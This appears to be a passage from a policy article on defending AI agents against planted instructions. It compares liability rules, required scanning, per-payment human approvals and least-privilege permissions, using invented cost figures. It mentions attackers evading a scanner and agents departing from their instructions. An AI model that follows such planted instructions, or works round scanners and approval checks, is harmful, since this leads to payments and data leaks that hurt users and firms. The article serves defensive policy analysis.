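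Britain also left out the online platforms and telephone companies where many scams begin. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns about gaps like this, where a party that could reduce a risk bears none of the loss. In its example, an employee who approves an agent's last step takes the blame, while whoever designed the faulty memory system behind that step does not.

### Limiting what agents can do

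A rule requiring scans could stay in force after they stop being worthwhile. In the example, a scan that catches less than 42% of attacks isn't worth $420 to society. If attackers learned to evade a required scanner and its detection rate fell from 80% to 30%, deployers would have to keep paying for scans that weren't worth the money until the regulator changed the rule. Trout and colleagues favor standards but accept that lawmakers could lock in a weak or outdated one.

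Trout and colleagues point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment, as a successful precedent. It published a standard for a new type of circuit breaker in 1996, and American electrical codes required the device three years later. That pace suited electrical fires, which don't adapt to new safeguards as attackers do. Trout and colleagues want AI standards to change much faster. They note that AIUC-1, a standard for agents published by Trout's employer, is updated every quarter, while the main international AI standard may take five years to revise.

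Narrower permissions are often a cheaper way to prevent the same harm. Security engineers call this least privilege: a program gets only the access its job requires. NIST's January notice lists it among the measures firms already use against attacks on agents. The Boston Consulting Group told NIST that security now depends less on what a model can generate than on what a system is allowed to do.

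Suppose that all the harm in the example comes from payments to new payees, and that requiring a person to approve each one would prevent 80% of it. At the earlier estimate of 60 cents per 10,000 texts, approvals cost $60 per million texts. They prevent $800 of harm, the same as scanning, at a seventh of the cost, and a deployer would choose them even if it bore only 7.5% of the loss. With approvals in place, $200 of harm remains. Scanning would then prevent $160 of harm at a cost of $420, so a rule that still required it would waste money.

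These figures are invented, and the comparison changes if agents can do other kinds of damage. If half the harm came from leaked data, approvals would prevent only $400 in losses. Scanning would then prevent another $480 and be worth adding. Restrictions can also keep an agent from doing its work. With the tool filter in the ActGuard tests, the agent completed only about 5% of its tasks. *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that asking for permission once, when a user sets up an agent, does little after the agent has been working on its own for a while. It recommends asking for confirmation before particular actions and keeping logs that can show where the agent departed from its instructions.

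A regulator could test how much damage planted instructions can cause through the finished agent, rather than choosing between scans and permissions. The bookkeeping firm could pass by scanning its invoices, requiring approval for new payees, or doing some of each. The tests would need new attacks regularly, and a small firm could hardly afford to run them, so the agent's vendor would probably have to test the standard set-up. The firm would then need a new test only if it gave the agent more power.
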